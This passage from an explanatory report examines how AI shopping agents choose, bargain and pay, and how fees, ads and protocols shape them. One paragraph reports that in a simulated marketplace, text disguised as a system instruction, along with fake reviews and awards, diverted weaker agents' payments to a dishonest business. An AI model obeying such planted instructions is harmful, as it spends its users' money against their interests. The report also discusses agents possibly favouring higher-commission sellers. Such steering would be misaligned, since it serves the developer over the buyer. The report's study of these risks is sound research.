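The products in the first three rows of the table were identical except for price or rating, so each test had one right answer. An agent choosing at random would have missed it 87.5 percent of the time. Most mistakes cost little, since missing a 1 percent discount on $100 headphones costs a dollar. With a 10 percent discount, GPT-4.1 failed only 1.2 percent of the time and the other two models never did. When explaining their choices, the agents sometimes noted the lower price but dismissed it as a display error, or said they had chosen the standard price.

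Newer models did better on price. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the 1 percent discount 63.7 percent of the time, Sonnet 3.7 missed it 21 percent of the time, and Sonnet 4 almost never did. But Sonnet 4 missed the better-rated product far more often than Sonnet 3.7 (28.7 percent compared with 6.7 percent). Developers have since released much more capable models, and Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Current agents probably make fewer plain mistakes, but the Sonnet results are a reason not to assume that the next release will fix every weakness.

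The agents were much more reliable when the request was specific. When it specified a budget, colour or brand, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes, and Claude Sonnet 4 erred only on colour, at a rate of 3.8 percent. A model's own tendencies matter most where the user hasn't stated a preference.

### What a place on the page is worth

A position effect is the change in a product's chance of selection that comes only from where it is listed. To separate it from the effects of price, ratings and tags, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for analysing choices from a fixed set of options. The model gives each product a score, *U*, which adds up points for its position, tags, price, rating, number of reviews and general appeal. The chance that the agent chooses product *j* is then

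P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) ÷ [exp(*U*₁) + exp(*U*₂) + … + exp(*U*₈)]

where exp is the exponential function. If one product's score is higher than another's by 1, the agent picks it exp(1), or about 2.7, times as often.

For GPT-4.1, a place in the top row adds 1.045 to the score compared with the bottom row. Compared with the fourth column, the first column adds 1.122, the second adds 0.019 and the third subtracts 0.013.

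Suppose all eight products are identical, so only position matters. The top-left product scores 1.045 + 1.122 = 2.167, and exp(2.167) is about 8.73. The bottom-right product scores 0, and exp(0) is 1. The eight exponentials add up to 23.36, so GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left product 8.73 ÷ 23.36 = 37.4 percent of the time and the bottom-right one 1 ÷ 23.36 = 4.3 percent of the time. If position had no effect, it would choose each product 12.5 percent of the time.

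| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| Bottom row | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 also favoured the top row, but in the two middle columns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the right side of the page. A shop therefore has no single spot that is best for every agent.

The same scores show how position compares with price. GPT-4.1's score for a product falls by 1.612 times the natural logarithm of the price. Suppose GPT-4.1 would choose two pairs of headphones equally often at the same price and position. If one costs $100 in the top row and the other costs $85 directly below, the $100 pair's score is higher by 1.045 − 1.612 × ln(100 ÷ 85) = 0.78, so GPT-4.1 would pick it more than twice as often.

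This reasoning does not hold if the two pairs are the same product. The formula predicts that an item priced 10 percent below seven identical ones would get about 14 percent of sales, but in the price tests GPT-4.1 chose that item 98.8 percent of the time. The logit model assumes the same amount of unexplained variation in every choice, but there is much less when products differ only in price. The 37.4 percent figure also comes from the formula, not from observed choices among identical products. Position probably matters most when products differ in several ways and none is clearly the best, which is common in ordinary shopping.

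The position effects remained when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only weakened the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Also telling them to put price first worked much better. A 10 percent price cut raised the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose a product by about 18 percent by default, and by 165 percent with the added instruction. The instruction also removed most of the advantage of an "overall pick" tag.

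The marketplace awards the tags and decides the order of the products. A "sponsored" tag slightly reduced a product's chances of being chosen, but a seller who pays for placement may still benefit overall. For GPT-4.1, the tag subtracted 0.248 points, while a move to the top row added 1.045. The marketplace therefore seems to keep much of its influence over shoppers when another company's AI chooses for them. That AI's developer determines, deliberately or not, how strongly the agent responds to the tags and the product order.

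### Model updates as demand shocks

While Allouah and colleagues were writing up their results, Google withdrew Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview and replaced it with the finished Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers reran part of the experiment on the new version with the same products at the same prices. A Kenmore washing machine's share of sales in its category fell by 25.6 percentage points, and a Fitbit watch's fell by 25.1. A different office lamp and a different toilet paper became the most popular in their categories. The old version had slightly favoured products in the bottom row of the page, while the new one favoured those in the top row.

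Economists call a sudden change in demand from an outside cause a demand shock. Sellers have always faced them, for example when fashions change, but here one company's software release shifted sales without any change in the products or the shoppers. The size of the shock depends on how much of their shopping people delegate to agents. If agents made 1 percent of all purchases and all ran on this model, a 25.6-point drop in the washing machine's share of agent purchases would lower its share of the whole market by about a quarter of a point. If agents made 25 percent of purchases, its market share would fall by more than 6 points.

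A model can also change while its name stays the same. When the researchers repeated the experiments in late September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row significantly more than it had in early August. They found no significant drift in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1.

### When sellers have agents too

In ACES, the agent chooses from a finished page and can't ask questions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) put AI agents on both sides of a simulated market built mainly by Microsoft researchers. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The researchers built one market of Mexican restaurants and another of contractors, and ran each experiment five times. The larger version had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses.

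An order had value only if it met all of the customer's requirements, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. The researchers set that value at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, a customer who paid $18 for an order that met every requirement came out $22 ahead, while one who paid $18 for an order without the outdoor seating lost $18.

The study covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and some small open-weight models. When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search, the proprietary models still did better than a customer who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu without knowing its other features.

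Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut the customers' total gain by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so it might have done better at a higher one.

This may be partly because the agents rarely shopped around. Most contacted only a few businesses, however many they had found. The agents chose the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and often never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this did harm, because longer lists led agents into conversations with unsuitable businesses whose offers could arrive early, though taking the first acceptable offer is sensible if later ones are no better. If real agents behaved this way, a restaurant could gain more by replying faster than by cutting its prices.

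A business's place in the search results hardly affected the leading models' choices. GPT-4.1, which strongly favored the top left in ACES, chose about equally often among three identical businesses wherever they appeared in the list. The tasks differed, since the agent in ACES compared eight unlike products at a glance, while this one could ask three businesses for details. Still, the different results make it risky to assume that a bias measured in one setting will appear in another, including a real shop.

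### Writing for the agent

Sellers can adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Allouah and colleagues picked one product at random in each category and gave GPT-4.1 its features, a screenshot of the page and the sales of all eight products. They asked it to rewrite the product's title without inventing anything, then repeated the same 200 trials with the new title.

In 18 of the 24 combinations of category and shopping agent, the change in sales was not statistically significant. In the other six, the product gained between 9 and 23.6 percentage points. In one of these, a mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the shopper after its new title moved its size, material and non-slip surface toward the front. With the same title, the mousepad gained about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and had no significant change with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

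A clearer title may help buyers as well as the seller. But only one of the eight sellers in each category rewrote its title, and its gains came from the other seven. If all eight did so, much of the advantage might cancel out, and each would still have to repeat the work for every major agent and every update.

Bansal and colleagues also tested less honest methods, including fake awards, invented customer reviews and text disguised as a system instruction to choose the business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of them. GPT-4o and some of the small open-weight models were much easier to fool, and the planted instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. Customers of the better models were therefore safer from manipulation, which gives developers a reason to compete on resistance to it if users can find out how resistant each model is.

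### From agents' choices to sellers' prices

Sellers set prices based partly on how their customers shop, so shopping by AI agents could change what everyone pays. Hadfield and Koh describe several ways this could happen. Agents can search more easily than people and may have more information about what is on offer, which would make sellers compete harder. They also cite a theoretical model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI system that only gives advice leads a monopolist to charge less by strategically biasing its recommendations. When agents do the buying, any systematic bias in their choices also changes the demand curve, which determines how many sales a seller loses by raising its price.

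The ACES estimates can illustrate this last effect. For a product with a small market share, the price coefficient is roughly the price elasticity of demand, about 1.6 for GPT-4.1 and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the simplest textbook case, where rivals keep their prices fixed, a seller maximizes profit by charging its cost multiplied by *e* ÷ (*e* − 1), where *e* is the elasticity. For a lamp that costs the seller $40 to supply, the best price would be about $105 if every buyer used GPT-4.1 and $74 if every buyer used Gemini 2.5 Flash. If they all used GPT-4.1 with the instruction to put price first, the elasticity would be about 9.2 and the best price $45.

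Real prices wouldn't move this much, because rivals would respond, and the estimates come from a single mock shop. Allouah and colleagues also note that 1.6 to 2.2 is close to what researchers have estimated for human shoppers, so the default settings don't look worse than the present situation. But the example suggests that the weight an agent gives to price by default could be worth a lot of money to buyers or sellers. A developer could change that weight with a sentence in the agent's instructions.

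Agents can also create market power by concentrating sales. In the logit model, a product's elasticity is the price coefficient multiplied by one minus its market share. With Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient of 1.623, a product with 5 percent of sales has an elasticity of 1.54, while the Fitbit watch, with 45 percent, has one of about 0.9. When elasticity is below 1, a higher price brings in more revenue, so the watch's seller could raise its price and earn more from fewer sales. That would probably be bad for buyers, but Hadfield and Koh point out that some distortions lower prices, so each case needs its own analysis.

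### Deliberate influence and side effects of training

A developer can influence purchases on purpose, for example by training a model to favour certain products, adding instructions that users don't see, or selling placement. None of the ACES results requires such intent. Google has no obvious reason to steer sales to the right-hand side of a page, or to the bottom row in one version and the top row in the next. These preferences look like unintended effects of training.

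Hadfield and Koh explain why such side effects are hard to rule out. Developers train models to pursue goals, but they can't write down everything a user might want, and they can't be sure which goal the finished model is pursuing. A shopping agent therefore has to make many small choices that no person has decided, such as how many dollars an extra tenth of a star in a product's rating is worth.

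Outsiders can find it difficult to tell whether an influence is deliberate. A preference that consistently favours the developer's own products or partners would be suspicious, while one that reverses with each update is more likely to be an accident. The penalty for "sponsored" tags is harder to classify because it appeared in models from all three companies. Each company may have trained its model to mark down advertised products, or the models may have learned to do so from text written by people who dislike adverts.

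The cause makes no immediate difference to a seller that loses a quarter of its sales, but it affects what to ask of the developer. The company's instructions and contracts might reveal a deliberate preference, but a side effect shows up only when someone tests the model. Once the tests are public, a developer that leaves a large side effect in place is responsible for that decision, even if it didn't intend the original bias. It may still have a good excuse, because instructing the model to ignore position didn't work, which suggests that some biases are hard to remove.

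Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that would show how each model's choices respond to a product's position on the page, price, ratings and tags. Regulators could use the same tests in their audits, and repeating the tests after every release would show sellers and users when an update had changed what an agent buys.

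## Who takes a fee from agent sales, and who writes the rules?

A company that runs a shopping agent has two groups of customers: the people who shop through it and the merchants who want to reach them. Economists call this a two-sided market. Each group joins because the other is there, and the company can charge either side or both. AI developers started with different business models. Forrester's *Zero-Click Search Comes For Checkout* reports that in late 2025 OpenAI charged merchants a fee on each sale, Google let them list products free and made its money from advertising, and the AI search company Perplexity limited its buying feature to paying subscribers.

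### Who bears a merchant's fee

In the simplest case, it doesn't matter whether a developer charges its fee to the shopper or the merchant. If the developer adds $4 to a shopper's bill for $100 headphones, the shopper pays $104 and the merchant gets $100. If the developer bills the merchant instead, and the merchant raises its price to $104, the shopper still pays $104 and the merchant still keeps $100. The choice matters when the merchant can't or won't set a different price for each place it sells.

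The table applies two commission rates to a $100 sale. The first, 0.3 percent, is what Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, now pays the companies behind some agents. The second, 15 percent, is hypothetical. The commission is a percentage of the raised price, so a merchant that wants to keep $100 after paying 15 percent has to charge 100 ÷ 0.85 = $117.65. With half pass-through, the merchant raises its price by half as much.

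| Commission | Passed on to the buyer | Buyer pays | Commission | Merchant keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | In full | $100.30 | $0.30 | $100.00 |
| 0.3% | Half | $100.15 | $0.30 | $99.85 |
| 15% | In full | $117.65 | $17.65 | $100.00 |
| 15% | Half | $108.82 | $16.32 | $92.50 |

Hardly anyone would notice a 0.3 percent fee. If the fee were 15 percent and the merchant passed half of it on to buyers, it would still give up $7.50 a sale. A merchant that used to make $5 on each pair would have to raise its price further or stop selling through the agent.

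Now suppose the developer forbids merchants to charge less anywhere else. A merchant sells 100 pairs a month, 10 of them through the agent at 15 percent commission, and needs to average $100 a pair after commission. It must charge a single price *p* such that 90*p* + 10 × 0.85*p* = 10,000, which gives $101.52. The commission comes to about $152 a month, and the 90 buyers who didn't use the agent pay about $137 of it.

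The agent's users pay only $1.52 extra, so they have little reason to shop elsewhere. If the developer doubled its commission to 30 percent, the price would rise to just $103.09. Without the rule, sellers who passed on the full commission would charge $142.86 through the agent, and most of its customers would presumably leave. The rule therefore removes much of the pressure to keep the commission low.

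Neither OpenAI's launch announcement for its checkout, *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), nor Shopify's documentation of its commissions includes such a rule. But a merchant that charges one price everywhere because it's easier to manage will spread the fee in the same way. OpenAI assured users in its announcement that the merchant's fee "doesn't affect their prices". The fee may not make the price in ChatGPT higher than the price on the merchant's website, but it could still raise both.

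### Buying inside ChatGPT

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) is a set of technical rules that OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe and released in September 2025. It was the basis for Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT.

A merchant first applies to OpenAI and submits its product catalogue. When a user asks for running shoes under $100, ChatGPT shows a list, with a "Buy" button beside products from merchants that have joined. The user taps the button and confirms the order, address and payment. ChatGPT sends these details to the merchant's system with a payment credential that works only for that merchant and amount. The merchant accepts or declines the order, takes the payment through a processor, ships the shoes and handles any return. It remains the legal seller, or "merchant of record".

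OpenAI decides which merchants can sell through ChatGPT. It also has more revealing data than they do. A merchant receives only the information it needs to fill the order, while OpenAI has the conversation in which the user explained what they wanted and turned down the alternatives.

OpenAI didn't disclose the fee at first. According to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*, the company promised to refund the fee on returned products and justified it by saying that the checkout "makes conversion faster and more likely". Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce* reports that OpenAI later confirmed a rate of 4 percent for Shopify merchants.

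OpenAI's 4 percent fee soon applied to few sales. OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout after finding that people compared products in ChatGPT but rarely paid there, according to Ryze, a marketing-software vendor. Shoppers who choose a product now pay on the merchant's own site. A vendor's blog is a weak source, but Walmart's experience is consistent with that account. Its checkout inside ChatGPT reportedly converted three times worse than ordinary links to its site, according to PPC Land, a news site for the advertising industry. Shopify's merchants can now sell through ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's assistants without transaction fees, The Keyword reports. The developer with the largest audience therefore failed to establish a 4 percent fee, though the cause seems to have been shoppers' habits more than resistance from merchants.

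### Google's protocol and Shopify's defaults

Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026 with partners that included Shopify, Walmart, Visa and Stripe. To use UCP, a merchant puts a file at a standard address on its website listing what its system can do, and agents read the file. The merchant does not have to apply first.

In Shopify's version, the agent sends a search such as "trail running shoes" to Shopify's catalogue and gets back a list of products. It adds one to a cart by sending back the product's identification code, then turns the cart into a checkout. The merchant's records show the order and the AI service it came from. As with ACP, the merchant is the legal seller, and it owns the customer relationship and data, according to Shopify.

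Merchants admit themselves under UCP, but that only makes them reachable. The agent's developer still decides which of them to show.

Many merchants haven't chosen to join AI shopping channels. According to Manic (2026), in *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel*, Shopify enrols eligible stores in new channels by default, and it shared their products with Meta on the day Meta's channel opened. On 28 September 2026, Shopify also opened its checkout to agents working inside a shopper's browser. These agents can change the delivery address, apply a discount code and, once the shopper agrees, place the order. McSaveney (2026) points out in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* that Shopify's documentation lists no way for merchants to turn this off.

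Digiday reported that Shopify had earlier barred "buy-for-me" agents that paid without a final review step. The new tools still require the shopper's approval but let the agent do the rest. Shopify set both policies for its merchants' stores, so a small shop might reasonably see Shopify, rather than any AI developer, as the company that writes its rules.

Control of the standards is also uneven. OpenAI published ACP under a licence that lets anyone use and adapt it, but the licence doesn't give anyone else a say in which merchants OpenAI accepts. A Tech Council steers UCP. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the council in April 2026, so Google and its first retail partners no longer control UCP alone. These are all large companies, and several run agents or marketplaces of their own. According to PPC Land, the French competition authority recommends that the industry develop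 such standards openly, so that no dominant player gains excessive influence over them.

Neither protocol has spread far on its own. In May 2026 the company Originality.ai scanned more than 3 million websites and found 26 that had implemented UCP. That count probably understates UCP's reach, because an agent can find many stores through Shopify's shared catalogue. Orders from AI-powered searches at Shopify stores grew nearly thirteenfold in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to Shopify, but this figure doesn't separate purchases that used a protocol from those where a person followed a link. The two standards still don't work with each other, so a merchant that wants both has to support both or pay a company like Shopify to do it.

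### Shopify's 0.3 percent

With Instant Checkout, merchants paid OpenAI. *Shopify Now Lets Stores Pay The Company Behind Your AI Shopping Agent* (Manic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Shopify began paying the companies behind agents 0.3 percent of orders for promoted products, and that it lets stores add more. The scheme is still an invitation-only trial.

According to Shopify's developer guide, *Earn with promoted placements*, a developer earns a commission if a buyer follows an agent's link and orders within seven days. The commission applies to every eligible item in the order, including items the agent never mentioned. Merchants in the United States can raise the rate through Shopify's advertising programme, to a total of 1.5 percent in the guide's example.

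Developers receive the extra commission only if the buyer pays in Shopify's shopping app or on its website, shop.com. For products that carry this commission, the search results link there instead of to the merchant's site. A merchant that pays more to attract agents therefore sends its customers to a Shopify site that also lists other merchants' products.

On a $100 order, 0.3 percent is 30 cents, which wouldn't cover the $1.20 that EY estimates for a complex agent task. A 1.5 percent commission would bring in $1.50, which is enough. A developer that wanted commissions to pay for its agent would have good reason to look for products with higher commission rates.

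### Advertising in the conversation

Advertising now matters more to OpenAI than checkout fees. The company announced plans for ads in January 2026 and began testing them in the United States on 9 February, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

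OpenAI chooses ads by the topic of the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, by past chats. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a purpose-built language model uses several turns of the conversation to work out what the user wants, and advertisers compete in an auction. In most campaigns the advertiser pays per click or bids for an outcome such as a sale, so OpenAI's ad income depends on what users do after seeing an ad.

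Advertising can cost a merchant far more than a commission. OpenAI cites as a success story an online retailer whose ads returned three times what it spent on them. The retailer spent about $33 on ads for every $100 of sales credited to them, about eight times the old 4 percent fee. Some of these customers may come back without another ad, which would lower the true cost. But the retailer can't easily charge more to people who clicked, so it spreads any ad costs it passes on across all its customers, just as it would under a rule against charging less elsewhere.

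In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors, explain what matters to them, ask questions and follow a link to the business's website. According to Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, OpenAI labels this conversation and keeps it separate from the user's original ChatGPT conversation. A sponsored agent is much like a salesperson in a shop, and people know how to treat salespeople, but it appears inside an app where the user was just getting advice that was supposed to be neutral.

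Two of OpenAI's rivals have decided against advertising. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads so that its answers would serve users. Perplexity, which had tested ads, dropped them early in the year "for fear of losing credibility and the trust of its users", according to the French authority, as quoted by PPC Land. The promise probably costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, which has several times as many users and a much larger free service to pay for. A company that bans ads may still accept commissions on sales, which can create an equally sharp conflict of interest.

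### Working for the buyer, paid by the seller

Suppose an agent finds the same headphones at two shops. One charges $100 and pays the agent's developer a 1.5 percent commission, and the other charges $95 and pays 0.3 percent. The developer earns $1.50 from the first sale and about 29 cents from the second. If the agent sends the buyer to the more expensive shop, the developer earns about $1.21 more and the buyer pays $5 more.

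A flat rate would reduce this problem. An earlier version of Shopify's *Earn with promoted placements* told developers that they had no need to compare rates when deciding what to promote, because every eligible product paid the same 0.3 percent. Under the current terms the rates can differ, and Shopify's search results list the commission on each promoted product, so an agent that reads them can see what each sale is worth to its developer. Even a flat percentage pays more on a $200 item than on a $100 one, and the scheme pays nothing on products from merchants outside Shopify.

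None of this shows that any agent has steered a buyer to a worse deal. A developer can hide the commission from the model that makes the choice or instruct the model to ignore it. In the ACES experiments, agents were slightly less likely to choose products tagged "sponsored", but that offers little reassurance because the tags earned the agents' developers nothing.

OpenAI's rules for Instant Checkout show how small the difference can be between neutral ranking and a preference for sellers who pay. OpenAI said it didn't favour Instant Checkout items in its product results. But when several merchants sold the same product, it ranked them partly on whether they had Instant Checkout, alongside price, quality and availability. The two statements are consistent if the fee affected only which shop got the sale and not which product ChatGPT recommended, though the sale is what matters to the shops.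 OpenAI said it ranked merchants this way to give users a better experience, and paying in fewer steps is convenient, but the rule also favoured merchants who paid the fee.

### Free access, labels and rivals

The best defence of advertising is that somebody has to pay for the free service. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, most of them presumably without a subscription, and OpenAI argues that ads help it offer them better models and higher limits than it otherwise could. Users of the free plan can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. A company that funded its assistant only through subscriptions would have less reason to please sellers, but it would exclude people who can't afford to subscribe.

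Ad revenue is small so far. A billion dollars a year spread over a billion weekly users is about $1 per user, which would pay for 25 answers a year at EY's 2023 estimate of 4 cents each. Answers have become much cheaper since then, but ads still can't have covered much of their cost in August. That share may grow, since ad revenue is rising quickly.

Commissions also give developers a reason not to recommend headphones that people will send back. Shopify takes back the commission if the buyer returns the product, and OpenAI refunded its fee. This incentive protects buyers from bad products better than from high prices, since someone who overpaid by $5 will rarely find out.

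Disclosure is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest. Shopify tells developers to label promoted products and to inform users of possible commissions before they act. It tells them not to bury the notice in a footer, but lets them choose the wording. A user who reads "we may earn a commission" learns that a conflict exists, but not that another shop charged $5 less and paid a lower commission rate. If the agent completes the purchase with little supervision, the label may go unread.

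Labels can also get lost before they reach the user. The magazine TIME has been making versions of its articles for AI systems to read, with information that brands pay to include. IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, a bulletin from an advertising trade body, warns that the "sponsored" label may disappear when a model blends such material into an answer. Perplexity has reportedly blocked the TIME material. Users also won't see a source's label if they never see the source. In the French authority's tests in May 2026, ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87.4 percent of shopping questions but cited it in only 1.0 percent of its answers. The authority cautions that these tests are only illustrative.

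The remaining check is competition, since anyone who distrusts ads in ChatGPT can use Claude or Perplexity. The risk of losing users gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep payment from influencing ChatGPT's answers. But this works better for visible ads than for a slight bias in recommendations, which users are as unlikely to notice as a shop missing from the results.

OpenAI says that ads never influence ChatGPT's answers. As evidence, it cites that its measures of user trust didn't change during the trial and that users dismissed few ads. But these results would look the same if the answers had shifted slightly and nobody had noticed. A direct test would be to ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a company starts advertising, using free accounts with ads on and free accounts with ads off. If the company's products came up more often afterwards only in the accounts with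 ads, that would show that ads were influencing the answers. A shift in both groups would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI might have updated the model, or the advertising might have influenced every user's answers.

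## What happens to prices when AI agents bargain and set them?

Most shopping agents pay the listed price. If buyers and sellers both send agents to haggle, the price will instead depend partly on whose model bargains better. Sellers could also let models set their listed prices, which would then depend on how those models react to one another. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly in simulations.

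### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long test marketplace in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 of its employees (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person's agent then got $100 to spend and worked alone, posting listings and haggling in ordinary language.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

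Anthropic compared prices for the same item across the four markets and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller would have, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each gap was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. Together they imply that an item would sell for about $5 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

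Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. The choice of model mattered more than the user's instructions, so whoever decides which model a user gets has influence over the outcome.

Participants rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale, and Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. This conclusion is less well supported than the price gap. Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so some may still have noticed.

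The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models. They traded with colleagues, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market competitive. The price estimates also cover only completed deals. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, part of the price gap comes from that rather than from better bargaining.

### Does the buyer's model or the seller's matter more?

In Project Deal, a better model helped buyers and sellers about equally. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the seller's model affected prices much more than the buyer's did. Nine models haggled over cars, electronics and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it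 by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

These are percentages of the retail price, so they understate how much the buyer's model matters. If the wholesale cost is 80 percent of the retail price, the two sides have only 20 points to bargain over, and 2.6 points is 13 percent of the gain from trade.

The supply-chain experiments in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reversed which side had private information. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was, and the two sides bargained over quantity and payment. The table shows the buyer's share of the gain when two OpenAI models, the stronger GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini, took each role.

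| | GPT-5-mini buys | GPT-5.2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini sells | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 sells | 35.2% | 37.9% |

The stronger model got more whether it was buying or selling. On average, a better seller lowered the buyer's result by about 11 points, while a better buyer raised it by about 7. Private information may explain part of Zhu and colleagues' result, since a buyer who can't see the seller's cost doesn't know when to stop pushing for a lower price. But it can't be the whole explanation, because here the buyer had the private information and the seller's model still affected the result somewhat more than the buyer's did.

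The table also shows why both sides might buy upgrades even though buyers end up with a smaller share. If neither side upgrades, the buyer gets 41.9 percent. If only the seller upgrades, the buyer's share drops to 35.2 percent, and upgrading too raises it only to 37.9 percent. The developer collects payment from both sides, while the total gain hardly changes.

Elsewhere in the study, more capable models did achieve a larger total gain. The strongest tier achieved 98.9 percent of the possible gain and the weakest 91 percent. The weakest tier also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, which the strongest tier never did.

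Between developers, however, capability was a poor predictor of which model got the larger share. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3 percent of the gain when it sold to the strongest models from Google and OpenAI. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. With $40 to share on the headphones, the buyer would get $16, $20 or $28. No developer is known to have chosen these splits, and the study doesn't identify which part of training produced them.

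Instructions mattered far more here than in Project Deal, where Anthropic's employees asked for a tough manner. The supply-chain researchers instead set each agent's patience, which accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in the split. A company can simply tell its agent to be patient, whatever its real deadline. Hadfield and Koh warn that if everyone designs agents this way, it could cause a race to the bottom that destroys some of the gain from trade.

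Shah, Agarwal and colleagues conclude in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) that better models don't negotiate better. They had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Human pairs typically settled at $230,000, while two of the models settled at $225,000, so the seller gained nothing over its minimum. However, each model bargained only against itself, so the test can show whether a model is better at buying than selling, but not whether a strong model would beat a weak one.

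### Agents that bid for work

Competition between agents can also push prices down. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated an online freelance marketplace where all the workers were AI agents. In each round, an agent could bid for jobs or give up that round's income to train. The marketplace weighed each bid against the agent's reputation.

When the marketplace published the previous round's winning bids, the agents undercut one another and pay kept falling. Pay held up better and the agents invested more in their skills when the bids were secret. In a separate comparison of eight language models, the one with the largest market share won nearly every job it bid for by asking for an average of 55 percent of the client's budget.

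Unlike a human worker, an AI agent can do many jobs at once, so the agents with the best reputations took a disproportionate share of the work. Inequality was much lower when jobs called for many different skills. The "wages" went to software, which has no living expenses, so we can infer little from the experiment about how far human pay would fall. But it does show that the marketplace's owner could move prices with a single decision about what bidders could see.

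### How sellers can collude without talking

Publishing prices can also keep them high. Sellers who see each other's prices may learn that undercutting leads to a price war, and so avoid it without any agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion.

Suppose *n* shops sell identical headphones that cost each shop $80, and buyers will pay up to $120. If every shop charges $120, each earns an equal share, Π ÷ *n*, of the total monthly profit Π. A shop that drops its price to $119 takes almost all of Π for one month. The other shops then cut their prices to cost, and no shop makes a profit again.

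The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar of next month's profit is worth today. Keeping the price high is worth

(Π ÷ *n*) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (Π ÷ *n*) ÷ (1 − δ)

while undercutting is worth about Π. A shop has no reason to undercut if (Π ÷ *n*) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ Π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two shops can therefore sustain the high price if δ is at least 0.5, four shops if it is at least 0.75, and ten if it is at least 0.9. More sellers make collusion harder because each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by undercutting the others.

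Software shortens the time between price changes, which raises δ. If shops reprice daily and the interest rate is 10 percent a year, δ is about 0.9997, which by this formula is high enough for more than 3,000 shops to collude. Nobody expects collusion on that scale. The formula shows that a high price could last, but not that sellers would reach one or agree on which one to charge, so researchers run experiments to find out.

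### From trial and error to language models

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied two programs that set prices for competing products. Both used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and updates it by trial and error. The programs couldn't communicate and started with no information about the market.

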